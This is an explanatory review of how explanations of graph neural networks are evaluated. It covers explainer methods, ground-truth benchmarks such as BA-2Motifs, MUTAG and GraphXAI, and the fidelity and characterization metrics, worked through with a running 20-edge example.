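# Evaluating explanations of graph neural networks: fidelity, random baselines and distribution shift

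## What a graph explanation is and what there is to test

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a social network as a graph with people as nodes and friendships as edges. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that might record an atom's element or a user's age. A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input and predicts something from it, such as whether a compound causes mutations or whether an account is fraudulent.

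Like other deep networks, GNNs output a class and a probability without giving a reason. Since about 2019, researchers have written many programs, called explainers, that score the parts of an input graph by their importance to a prediction and so mark the piece supposedly responsible for it. It is much less clear how to tell whether an explainer has marked the right piece. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a broad overview of the field, still lists as unsolved how to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model or merely plausible to a human.

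### Message passing

Most GNNs work by message passing. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, split each layer of the network into three steps. The layer first computes a message for every pair of linked nodes from the two nodes' current representations. (A representation is the list of numbers that the network holds for a node; at the start it is just the node's features.) Each node then pools the messages from its neighbours, say by adding or averaging them. Last, the layer combines the pooled message with the node's old representation to produce a new one. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, give one common version, which amounts to

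$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \Big[\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u}{c_{uv}} \Big]\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ and $h_v'$ are the representations of node $v$ before and after the layer, $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $W$ holds the layer's learned weights, $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, and $c_{uv}$ is a normalising constant that often depends on how many neighbours $u$ and $v$ have.

After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours. After two it also depends on their neighbours, whose information arrived next door in the previous round. After K layers it depends on the nodes within K steps, and this region is the node's K-hop receptive field. Ying and colleagues built their method on the fact that nothing else can enter the prediction for that node, so an explainer need only search there. (There is a small exception. Where $c_{uv}$ counts neighbours, an edge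 just outside the field can still matter by changing a count.)

What happens after the last layer depends on the task. In node classification, a classifier assigns a class to a node based on that node's representation. In graph classification, a readout step first merges the representations of all the nodes into one, by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and the classifier then labels the whole graph. Every edge is therefore a candidate for the explanation in graph classification, and the important edges need not be connected to each other, because the readout can combine evidence from distant parts of the graph.

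### From scores to a subgraph

An explainer takes a trained GNN, an input graph and the prediction, and returns a score for each edge or each node. Evaluators often have to convert between edge scores and node scores, and the conversions are rough. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, gave each edge the average of its two end nodes' scores when they ran a node-scoring method as a baseline. Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, gave each node the sum of its edges' scores, which favours nodes with many edges.

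*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) calls a full set of such scores a mask. A soft mask holds values between 0 and 1, and a hard mask holds only zeros and ones. Converting a soft mask into a hard one requires choosing how much to keep. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, lists three ways: keep every edge that scores above a threshold, keep the top k edges, or drop a fixed share of edges. The remaining edges form the explanation subgraph.

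An invented example shows how much depends on the cut. It follows the usual evaluation scheme, which *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) describes: generate a random base graph, attach a motif (a small fixed pattern), train a GNN, and see what the explainer marks. The graph has 20 edges. Four, m1 to m4, form the motif, which determines the graph's label. The other sixteen, b1 to b16, are random background. The GNN predicts the correct class with confidence 0.90. An explainer then scores the edges as follows.

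| Edge | Score | Part of the motif? |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.92 | yes |
| m2 | 0.85 | yes |
| m3 | 0.71 | yes |
| b1 | 0.64 | no |
| m4 | 0.40 | yes |
| b2 to b16 | below 0.30 | no |

Keeping the top four edges or using a threshold of 0.5 gives an explanation with three motif edges (m1, m2 and m3) and one other edge (b1). A threshold of 0.7 would have dropped b1, and keeping five edges would have recovered the whole motif. The scores alone do not determine which cut is right, and *PowerGraph* acknowledges that no size is the "good" one.

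Removing a larger explanation tends to damage the model's prediction more, whatever edges the explanation contains, so an evaluator can hold the size fixed. The standard measure of size is sparsity, the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out. For a single graph it is $1 - |m|/|M|$, where $|m|$ counts the selected edges and $|M|$ counts all of them, which here gives 1 − 4/20 = 0.80. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, advise comparing explainers only at equal sparsity.

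"Remove" also has more than one meaning. *GInX-Eval* (2023) distinguishes hard removal, which deletes edges so that the graph has fewer edges and nodes, from soft removal, which keeps the edges but sets their weights to zero. Both have the same effect on the sum in the formula above, but they may have different effects elsewhere in the network. If the four selected edges were a node's only links, that node still counts towards a mean readout after soft removal but not after hard removal. The constant $c_{uv}$ may or may not change, depending on whether the code counts edges or adds up their weights. Two evaluators can therefore remove the same four edges and get different confidences from the same GNN. Some methods leave the edges unchanged. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sets the features of the excluded nodes to zero,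 on the grounds that graphs are very sensitive to changes in structure.

### How explainers arrive at their scores

The 2020 survey by Yuan and colleagues sorts methods for explaining individual predictions into four families, according to whether they use gradients, perturb the input, decompose the output or fit a simpler surrogate model. Evaluations mostly compare gradient and perturbation methods. Other methods try to describe a model's general behaviour, for instance by generating a graph that the model assigns to a class with high confidence.

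Gradient saliency scores a node by the size of the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes as one input number changes slightly. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, were among the first to try it on graphs, and they noticed that it does not quite measure what caused a prediction. In their toy task, sick nodes infect their neighbours, and saliency gave a high score to the newly infected node itself, because a node that starts out sicker ends up sicker. They also pointed out that an edge without features has no gradient, even if its presence matters. The usual fix is to give each edge a weight and take the gradient with respect to that weight.

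Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the value of the input, so a feature that equals zero gets no credit however steep the slope. Integrated Gradients goes further and averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, usually all zeros, to the actual input. *BAGEL* (2022) gives it for the features $x_v$ of a node as

$$(x_v - x') \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x_v - x'))}{\partial x_v}\, d\alpha$$

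The averaging helps where the output has levelled off. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 0.5 as a feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stay flat. At a feature value of 1 the gradient is zero, so saliency and Input×Gradient both return zero, while Integrated Gradients returns the full 0.5.

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline to the input, which is a weakness on graphs because an edge is either present or absent. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, call the method ill-suited to graphs for this reason. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applied it to edges anyway, by scaling each message from fully absent to fully present. It reported that partially present edges in later layers alter the gradient that reaches earlier layers,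 which makes information that travels a long way look less important than it is.

GNNExplainer belongs to the perturbation family. For each prediction it learns a soft mask over the edges by gradient descent, adjusting the mask until the GNN gives its original answer on the masked graph, with penalties that keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. Ying and colleagues state the aim as maximising the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$,

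$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. (They mask node features too, which the formula leaves out.) The trained GNN does not change, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the method simply looks for the subgraph that leaves the GNN least uncertain. This rewards a subgraph for preserving the prediction. It does not check whether the prediction would collapse without it.

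PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, keeps essentially the same objective but trains one small neural network to score the edges of every graph. The network uses the GNN's representations of an edge's two end nodes to score how likely the edge is to belong in the explanation. The top-ranked edges form the subgraph. Once trained, the network can score a new graph's edges without further optimisation.

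SubgraphX, from the 2021 paper by Yuan and colleagues, searches over connected subgraphs directly. Its tree search prunes nodes from the graph step by step and scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value. This quantity from game theory is roughly the average change in the GNN's output when the candidate joins a random selection of the nodes around it. The search is slow, taking about 78 seconds per graph on 50 small molecules, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer, though PGExplainer first needed 362 seconds of training.

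The remaining families appear less often in comparisons. Decomposition methods split the output score and pass the shares back layer by layer to the input nodes. Surrogate methods perturb the input many times and fit a simple model to the GNN's outputs. Longa and colleagues add a fifth family, which learns to build an explanation piece by piece.

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a GNN that has already been trained, without changing it. Other models select a subgraph themselves as part of making a prediction. Matuszek and colleagues name ProtGNN, ProGReST and PGIB, which base their decisions on prototype subgraphs. These models' explanations need testing too, because a subgraph can be unfaithful even if the model selected it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if it is sufficient (the prediction holds when the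 rest of the graph changes) and necessary (the prediction changes when the explanation does). It proves that for some tasks, a minimal subgraph that determines the class has zero faithfulness. Necessity can fail, for example, when a graph contains two copies of the decisive pattern. One copy is enough to determine the class, but deleting it doesn't change the prediction because the other copy remains.

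### Two datasets and three questions

Luo and colleagues built BA-2Motifs to have a known answer. Each graph starts from a Barabási–Albert graph, a random graph that grows by linking new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones. Half the graphs then receive a five-node "house" and the other half a five-node cycle, and this motif determines the class. The graphs average about 25 nodes and 25 edges. The paper gives the number of graphs as 800 in its text and 1,000 in its table. All node features equal 1, so the class information lies entirely in the structure, and Input×Gradient reduces to the plain gradient. But a house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a GNN could separate the classes by detecting that edge, or the triangle it creates, without using the rest of the motif.

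MUTAG consists of real molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The name covers two collections, one of 188 molecules with about 20 bonds each and one of 4,337 molecules. Neither has a planted explanation, so evaluators rely on chemistry, and they disagree about what it implies. Ying and colleagues credited GNNExplainer with finding a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues observed that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they counted only the two groups as correct and criticized GNNExplainer for including the ring. A year later Yuan and colleagues, using the smaller collection, praised SubgraphX for identifying carbon rings precisely. None of the three based their judgment of the ring on what the GNN being explained had computed.

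I think most of this confusion comes from running three questions together.

An explanation can be tested in three ways. The first is whether it matches the true cause of the label. The answer depends on the chemistry, or on the program that generated the graphs, and not on the GNN. *PowerGraph* calls this a focus on the phenomenon and ignores the model's predictions when it evaluates explanations this way. The second is whether the explanation matches what this model uses. The third is whether it contains information that some model could use, even if this one does not.

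The usual terms for part of this come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Agreement with a chemist's view of MUTAG is evidence of plausibility. The paper warns that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences. *GInX-Eval* uses the term informativeness for the question about information that any model could use.

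The three can differ even in the 20-edge example. Measured against the planted motif, the explanation has three edges right, one wrong (b1) and one missing. The GNN may rely on the motif alone, in which case the explainer made a mistake by including b1. Or b1 may have tended to accompany the motif in the training graphs, and the GNN learned to rely on it, in which case the explainer correctly reported a shortcut. The four marked edges are the same in both cases. Matuszek and colleagues make this point about molecules, where an odd attribution cannot by itself show whether the explainer failed or the model learned a shortcut. To resolve this, they set the weights of 14 GNNs by hand, so that the rule each one follows is known in advance.

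Informativeness can differ from both. Suppose the GNN reaches its 0.90 from m1 and m2 and does not use m3. Marking m3 is then unfaithful to this GNN, even though m3 is part of the true cause. A new network trained on graphs that keep m3 might well learn the class from it.

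## Comparing the explanation with a known answer

The most direct test of an explanation is to compare it with a known answer. *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator starts with graphs that have a ground-truth explanation, meaning the part of each graph that determines its label, and trains a GNN on them until the GNN is accurate on unseen graphs. The evaluator then measures how well an explainer's scores agree with the ground truth.

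If a program planted the motif, the ground truth is where the program put it. For real molecules, experts can mark the responsible atoms, but qualified people are hard to find and few such datasets exist. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses tasks where a simple rule determines the answer, such as whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, so a program can label the molecules and mark the ring atoms.

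### Scoring the overlap

In the 20-edge example, the motif is m1 to m4 and the explainer marked m1, m2, m3 and b1. That makes three true positives (TP), one false positive (FP), which is b1, and one false negative (FN), which is m4. The common overlap scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{3}{4}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN} = \frac{3}{5}$$

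Precision is the share of marked edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the explainer marked. The Jaccard index penalises both wrongly marked edges and missed ones. Accuracy, the share of all 20 edges classified correctly, is a poor choice here because an explainer that marked nothing would still score 0.80, compared with 0.90 for this explanation.

All of these measures depend on where the evaluator cuts off the edge scores. With the same edge scores, a threshold of 0.7 gives a Jaccard index of 0.75, and keeping five edges gives 0.80. An evaluator who keeps four edges because the motif has four is also using part of the known answer, since nobody would know the right size on a real problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* warns about this kind of leakage.

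The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) does not require a cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge outscores a randomly chosen background edge. Of the 4 × 16 = 64 such pairs in the example, only one is in the wrong order (b1 outscores m4), so the ROC AUC is 63/64, or about 0.98.

ROC AUC can make an explainer look better than it is when the motif is a small part of the graph. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, four of them in the motif, and the explainer ranks ten background edges above all four. The ROC AUC is still 0.99, although a user who read the top ten edges would find nothing correct. The area under the precision–recall curve, computed as the average of the precision at each motif edge, is only 0.19. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* contrasts the two measures, and the area under the precision–recall curve seems clearly better for motifs that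 are small relative to the graph.

### GraphXAI

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (2022; published in *Scientific Data* in 2023). They built GraphXAI, a library of datasets, explainers and metrics, and ShapeGGen, a generator meant to avoid known problems with planted motifs.

ShapeGGen builds one large graph whose nodes the GNN must classify. It starts from many copies of a motif, grows each into a small subgraph by preferential attachment, and links the subgraphs together. A node belongs to class 0 if one motif touches its immediate neighbourhood and class 1 if two do. The standard version, SG-Base, starts from 1,200 house-shaped motifs and has 13,150 nodes. Each node has 11 features, four of them informative about its class. The user can change the motif, the number of informative features,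 how similar linked nodes are, and how strongly a protected feature (a stand-in for something like gender) correlates with the label.

The generator supplies the ground-truth important nodes, edges and features for every node. I doubt that this ground truth is as clean as intended. The node mask marks all motif nodes within the GNN's receptive field, which is three hops in SG-Base, but the label depends only on motifs within one hop. An explainer that correctly left out a house motif three hops away would therefore lose recall. Some features also correlate with the class, so a GNN may get part of its answer from them without counting motifs.

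The library's molecular data include three tasks that Agarwal and colleagues scored. The benzene set has 12,000 molecules labelled by whether they contain a benzene ring. The fluoride-carbonyl set has 8,671, and a positive molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (C=O). They reduced MUTAG from 4,337 molecules to 1,768 by keeping only those whose labels match the presence or absence of certain toxic groups. This makes the annotations fit the labels but excludes the molecules that the rule gets wrong. The paper also doesn't settle the old dispute about carbon rings. It counts rings with NH₂ or NO₂ as valid explanations when it introduces its metric, but its summary of the data lists only the NH₂ and NO₂ groups.

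Their accuracy metric allows for several valid answers. If $\zeta$ is the set of acceptable ground-truth masks and $M^p$ is the explainer's mask, then

$$\mathrm{GEA} = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \mathrm{Jaccard}(M^g, M^p)$$

so an explainer gets credit for whichever answer it matches best. This works when a molecule has two benzene rings and the GNN relies on one of them. It works less well if the GNN uses both. The paper describes each ring as an explanation of its own, and if $\zeta$ holds only single rings, marking one ring perfectly scores 1 while marking two separate rings perfectly scores 6/12, or 0.5.

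Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers, keeping the top 25% of nodes, edges or features each time. They explained two GNN designs on SG-Base: GIN, which adds up the neighbours' messages, and GCN, which weights them by the number of neighbours. Here are the accuracy scores for six of the explainers and for nodes picked at random. (Grad-CAM is a gradient method that works from the network's later layers.)

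| Explainer | SG-Base, GIN | SG-Base, GCN | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
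| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

On the generated ShapeGGen datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found SubgraphX 146% more accurate than the other explainers. But its score of 0.324 is still a poor match to the known answer. With the GIN, three of the eight explainers scored below random: GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and PGMExplainer, a surrogate method that scored 0.133.

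The random score on SG-Base halves when the GCN replaces the GIN, even though random picks do not depend on the GNN and the graph and its motifs are the same in both columns. Nothing in the metric's definition explains the drop. The three explainers that scored below random have nearly the same scores in both columns, so whether they beat chance depends on which random score one trusts.

No explainer is reliably good on the molecules. SubgraphX has the best score on benzene but nearly the worst on fluoride-carbonyl. One reason may be that it returns a single connected piece, while the fluoride and the carbonyl group can sit in different parts of a molecule. That cannot explain why Grad-CAM, which has no such restriction, scores even lower on fluoride-carbonyl. On MUTAG, only Grad-CAM clearly beats the random baseline. The fixed 25% cut lowers all the MUTAG scores because it keeps about seven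 atoms of an average 29-atom molecule, and an NO₂ group has only three. Even an explanation that covers the group completely therefore scores about 3/7, or 0.43.

GraphXAI also measures stability, fairness and unfaithfulness, a score based on how far the GNN's output shifts when it is given only the explanation. For edge explanations on SG-Base, SubgraphX agreed best with the planted answer (accuracy 0.271) but had the highest unfaithfulness score (0.548, against 0.419 for random edges). PGExplainer had the lowest unfaithfulness score (0.171), but its accuracy was below random.

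### Why a mismatch need not be the explainer's fault

If the GNN learned another way to predict the label, a faithful explanation should differ from the ground truth. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) explain how this happens in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified.

Bias terms, the constants that a network adds whatever its input, can let a GNN classify graphs correctly without using the expected motif. Suppose graphs of class A contain motif A and graphs of class B contain motif B. The GNN can learn to look only for motif B and let the constants favour A whenever B is missing. It then classifies every graph correctly but never uses motif A, so no explainer can find that motif in its reasoning. This could happen on BA-2Motifs if a GNN detected houses and classified everything else as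 a cycle. Where a class has no motif of its own, as with molecules that lack a benzene ring, the ground truth is empty and any non-empty explanation has a Jaccard index of zero. Evaluators should leave such graphs out of the average.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* reports that smaller motifs can serve in place of the planted house, so the house is not always the best answer. Suppose again that the GNN in the 20-edge example uses only m1 and m2. An explainer that marks exactly those two edges is perfectly faithful, but its Jaccard index is only 2/4, or 0.5. The actual explanation is worse because it includes the useless b1, yet it scores higher, at 0.6.

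If a GNN classifies little better than chance, it has not learned the planted rule, so there is no reason to expect an explanation of its behaviour to contain the motif. Even an accurate GNN may have an architecture that forces it to process parts of the graph outside the motif. For example, when a layer averages over all neighbours, background nodes dilute the signal from the motif, and an accurate explanation of the computation would include those nodes.

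The remaining pitfall favours explainers instead, because some ground truths are so easy to find that a rule that ignores the GNN finds them too. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* gives two examples of such rules. One marks the nearest neighbours. The other ranks nodes by personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walk visits each node if it keeps returning to the target node. In BA-Shapes, an early benchmark, the GNN must predict whether a node belongs to a house-shaped group of nodes attached to a random graph. Any two nodes of a house are at most two steps apart, so marking everything within two steps of the target node recovers the whole house. An explainer could therefore score well on BA-Shapes by favouring nearby nodes.

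### Conditions for a fair comparison

Faber and colleagues did not conclude that known answers are useless. They recommended synthetic benchmarks built to avoid these pitfalls and supplied three, which their code calls infection, community and saturation. They used them to test several gradient methods along with GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer. Taken with the advice in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, their argument implies that an overlap score is fair to the explainer only if:

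- the graph contains one piece of evidence for the label, without duplicates, shortcuts or sufficient sub-parts;
- the evaluator scores only classes that the GNN recognises by something present in the graph;
- simple rules that ignore the GNN score badly on the same graphs;
- the GNN is close to perfect on unseen graphs, and its architecture suits the task;
- the evaluator chooses the cut without looking at the answer.

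These conditions are hard to meet together, particularly the first, because almost any motif larger than an edge has parts, and a GNN may be able to make its prediction from just one of them.

The GNN must also be able to detect the motif. Message passing cannot distinguish every pair of graphs. If all nodes have the same features, it cannot tell two separate triangles from one ring of six nodes, because in both, every node has two neighbours just like itself. Fontanesi and colleagues design their benchmarks around this limit using the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which gives each node a colour and then repeatedly recolours it according to the colours of its neighbours. An ordinary message-passing GNN can tell two graphs apart only if this algorithm can. Fontanesi and colleagues run the algorithm on real molecules, look for groups of molecules in which some colour pattern separates the classes,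 and take the matching substructure as the ground truth.

This gave them 15 datasets drawn from 11 existing collections, and their code can generate more than 2,000 others. The motifs come from real molecules, so they are more varied than houses attached to random graphs. But the method guarantees only that a GNN could learn the pattern. It can't guarantee that a particular GNN did, and Fontanesi and colleagues call their motifs proxy explanations. (One partial check is to treat the annotations as if an explainer had produced them and put them through a retraining test, as *GInX-Eval* does.)

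### A recent case with a known generating rule

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GNNs to tell apart two kinds of random graph, without planting a motif in either. Each graph had 300 nodes and the same average number of links. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar degree (number of links). Barabási–Albert graphs have a few very well-connected nodes. Each node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are linked to each other) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k links.

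Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained three architectures with one to four layers, and every model reached 100% accuracy. They then used GNNExplainer, the only explainer in the study, to score the importance of each feature. They expected degree to score highest because, in theory, the two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed. However, neighbours' average degree and core number mostly scored as high or higher. The clustering coefficient scored low, as expected. The scores also varied with the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed used to initialise the model.

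A second experiment used three classes of rewired copies of four real networks, including the internet and the US airport network. The first class kept only the numbers of nodes and links, the second also kept every node's degree, and the third also kept the pattern of which degrees link to which. The models were again perfectly accurate, and the importances varied even more.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov conclude that GNNExplainer's importances don't support general claims about what distinguishes the graphs. That seems right, but their comparison with theory is weaker evidence against the explainer than it looks. The way the graphs were generated doesn't determine which feature a GNN must use. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node is added with three links, practically every node has a core number of exactly three. All nodes have at least three links, and if nodes are removed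 from newest to oldest, each has only three left when it is removed. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, core numbers vary, so a GNN could separate the classes by core number alone. Degree is harder for these models to use. They average over nodes before classifying, and the average degree is the same in both classes, so they would have to transform degree before averaging. A high importance score for core number may therefore accurately reflect what the GNN uses.

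The dependence on the seed is more troubling, but it can also be interpreted in two ways, as the paper acknowledges. A different seed may have produced a GNN that relies on other features, or GNNExplainer may have produced a different mask for a GNN that behaves similarly. Running the explainer several times on one fixed GNN would help distinguish these possibilities.

### What agreement and disagreement license

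An explainer does not have access to the ground truth. If the label can be predicted only from the motif, and no simple rule finds the motif, an explainer that consistently marks it has most likely found it through the GNN. Agreement with the ground truth is then good evidence that the explanation is faithful, at least for GNNs and tasks of that kind. If the GNN could have used a shortcut instead, agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible.

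It is unclear how often overlap with the ground truth and faithfulness to the GNN disagree in practice. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers both by overlap with the ground truth and by whether their explanations were necessary and sufficient for the GNN's prediction. The two rankings correlated strongly on BA-Shapes, on a similar benchmark with planted cycles, and on a mutagenicity dataset. GraphXAI's benzene results show the opposite pattern. Across its eight explainers, the rank correlation between accuracy and faithfulness works out at about −0.81. Integrated Gradients had the best faithfulness score and the worst accuracy, well below random. The GNN may have recognised benzene by something less than the full ring, or the faithfulness score may have been misleading, but we can't determine which from the overlap scores.

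Disagreement with the known answer is weaker evidence than agreement, because the error may lie in the explainer, the GNN or the ground truth. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on another explainer, compares collecting a model's true explanation to "asking the trained model what it was thinking about". An evaluator can't do that, but can change the input and see how the model's output changes. If b1 is the explainer's mistake in the 20-edge example, deleting it should leave the GNN's confidence near 0.90.

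## Measuring fidelity by removing and keeping the explanation

Deleting b1 would test one edge, but evaluators usually test the whole explanation at once. They either delete the explanation and give the GNN what remains, or delete everything else and give the GNN only the explanation. If the explanation contains what the GNN relies on, the GNN's confidence should fall in the first case but not in the second. Neither test requires knowing the correct explanation, so evaluators can use both on real data.

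Suppose that deleting the four marked edges of the 20-edge graph (m1, m2, m3 and b1) lowers the GNN's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, and that the four edges alone give 0.80. The first fall is 0.30 and the second is 0.10. In their 2020 survey, Yuan and colleagues average these two falls over N graphs and call the results Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, or Fid+ and Fid− for short:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i}\big)$$

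Here $S_i$ is the explanation subgraph, $G_i \setminus S_i$ is the rest of the graph, and $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ is the probability that the GNN gives to class $y_i$. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. A Fid+ of 0.30 means little without knowing the Fid+ from deleting four random edges.

The accuracy form of each score is much coarser, because it replaces the probability with 1 if the GNN predicts class $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. If the example has two classes, the GNN still predicts the original class at probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80, so the graph adds nothing to either score.

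Probabilities can also understate the effect of a removal when the GNN is very confident. If its raw scores for two classes (the logits) differ by 10 and the removal halves the difference, the probability of the predicted class falls by less than 0.01. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, use the logit as their main output and report that conclusions can change with the choice of output.

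### Necessity and sufficiency

Fid+ measures necessity, meaning how much the prediction depends on the explanation. Fid− measures sufficiency, meaning how well the explanation supports the prediction by itself. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a chat group that a GNN classifies as sports lovers. A few of the soccer fans may be necessary, because removing them changes the prediction, but not sufficient to produce it alone. Nearly the whole group is sufficient, but it also includes unnecessary members who only like snacks.

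The two scores can rank the same explainers very differently. Yuan and colleagues compared seven explainers on BA-2Motifs, using explanations that left out 70% of the graph. PGExplainer had the best Fid− (0.02) but the second-worst Fid+ (0.11), while SubgraphX had a Fid− of 0.07 and a Fid+ of 0.86.

A high Fid+ shows only that the prediction depends on some part of the explanation, not that every part matters. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, use a stricter test of necessity. They sample subgraphs that lack at least part of the explanation and count how often the predicted class changes. Padding an explanation with useless nodes lowers this score, because a sample that lacks only the padding keeps its class.

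### The true label or the model's prediction

The formulas above do not specify whether $y_i$ is the true label or the class that the GNN predicted for the intact graph. The scores describe how the explanation relates to the phenomenon if $y_i$ is the true label, but they describe the model if it is the predicted class. The survey is unclear about which it means. It calls $y_i$ the original prediction, but its accuracy formula also checks whether the GNN's prediction on the original graph equals $y_i$, which would always be true under that definition.

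The choice between the predicted class and the true class makes no difference for graphs that the GNN classifies correctly, but it can reverse the sign of Fid+ for the others. Suppose there are only two classes and the GNN was 90% confident in the wrong one for the 20-edge graph. Fid+ is still 0.30 on the predicted class, but deleting the explanation raises the probability of the true class from 0.10 to 0.40, so Fid+ on the true class is −0.30. The negative value makes sense because the explanation marked the evidence that misled the GNN. In an average over many graphs, however, it would cancel out a correctly classified graph with a Fid+ of 0.30.

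Users have to choose between the two targets in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, part of a widely used GNN library. Its scores for model explanations are

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,G\setminus S} = \hat{y}_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\,S} = \hat{y}_i\big)$$

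where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class, the superscript shows which part of the graph the GNN received, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each score is simply the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. For phenomenon explanations, the library compares whether the GNN was right before and after, and takes the absolute value of the difference. A corrected mistake therefore counts as much as a new one. If deleting the explanations spoils three correct predictions out of ten and corrects one wrong one, Yuan and colleagues' signed formula with true labels gives 0.2 and the library gives 0.4.

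With only two classes, the GNN's correctness changes exactly when its prediction changes, so the library's two versions return the same number for any explanation.

### GraphFramEx and the characterization score

Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, organised these choices into a protocol for node classification. The evaluator first decides whether to explain the phenomenon or the model, then whether to use hard or soft masks, and then how to cut the masks to size. The protocol combines the two fidelities into a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−:

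$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid}^+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \mathrm{Fid}^-}}$$

The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. In the running example, equal weights give

$$\frac{1}{0.5/0.30 + 0.5/0.90} = 0.45$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its inputs, so excellent sufficiency cannot make up for poor necessity. With necessity at 0.30 and sufficiency at 0.90, the ordinary average would be 0.60. The harmonic mean varies greatly with the weights, from 0.35 with a weight of 0.8 on necessity to 0.64 with a weight of 0.8 on sufficiency.

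Amara and colleagues found that shallow methods such as personalised PageRank scored best and took the least time on the popular synthetic benchmarks. Gradient methods did best on more complex graphs with meaningful node features. No method was best on every criterion. They also applied the protocol to fraud detection in eBay transaction graphs.

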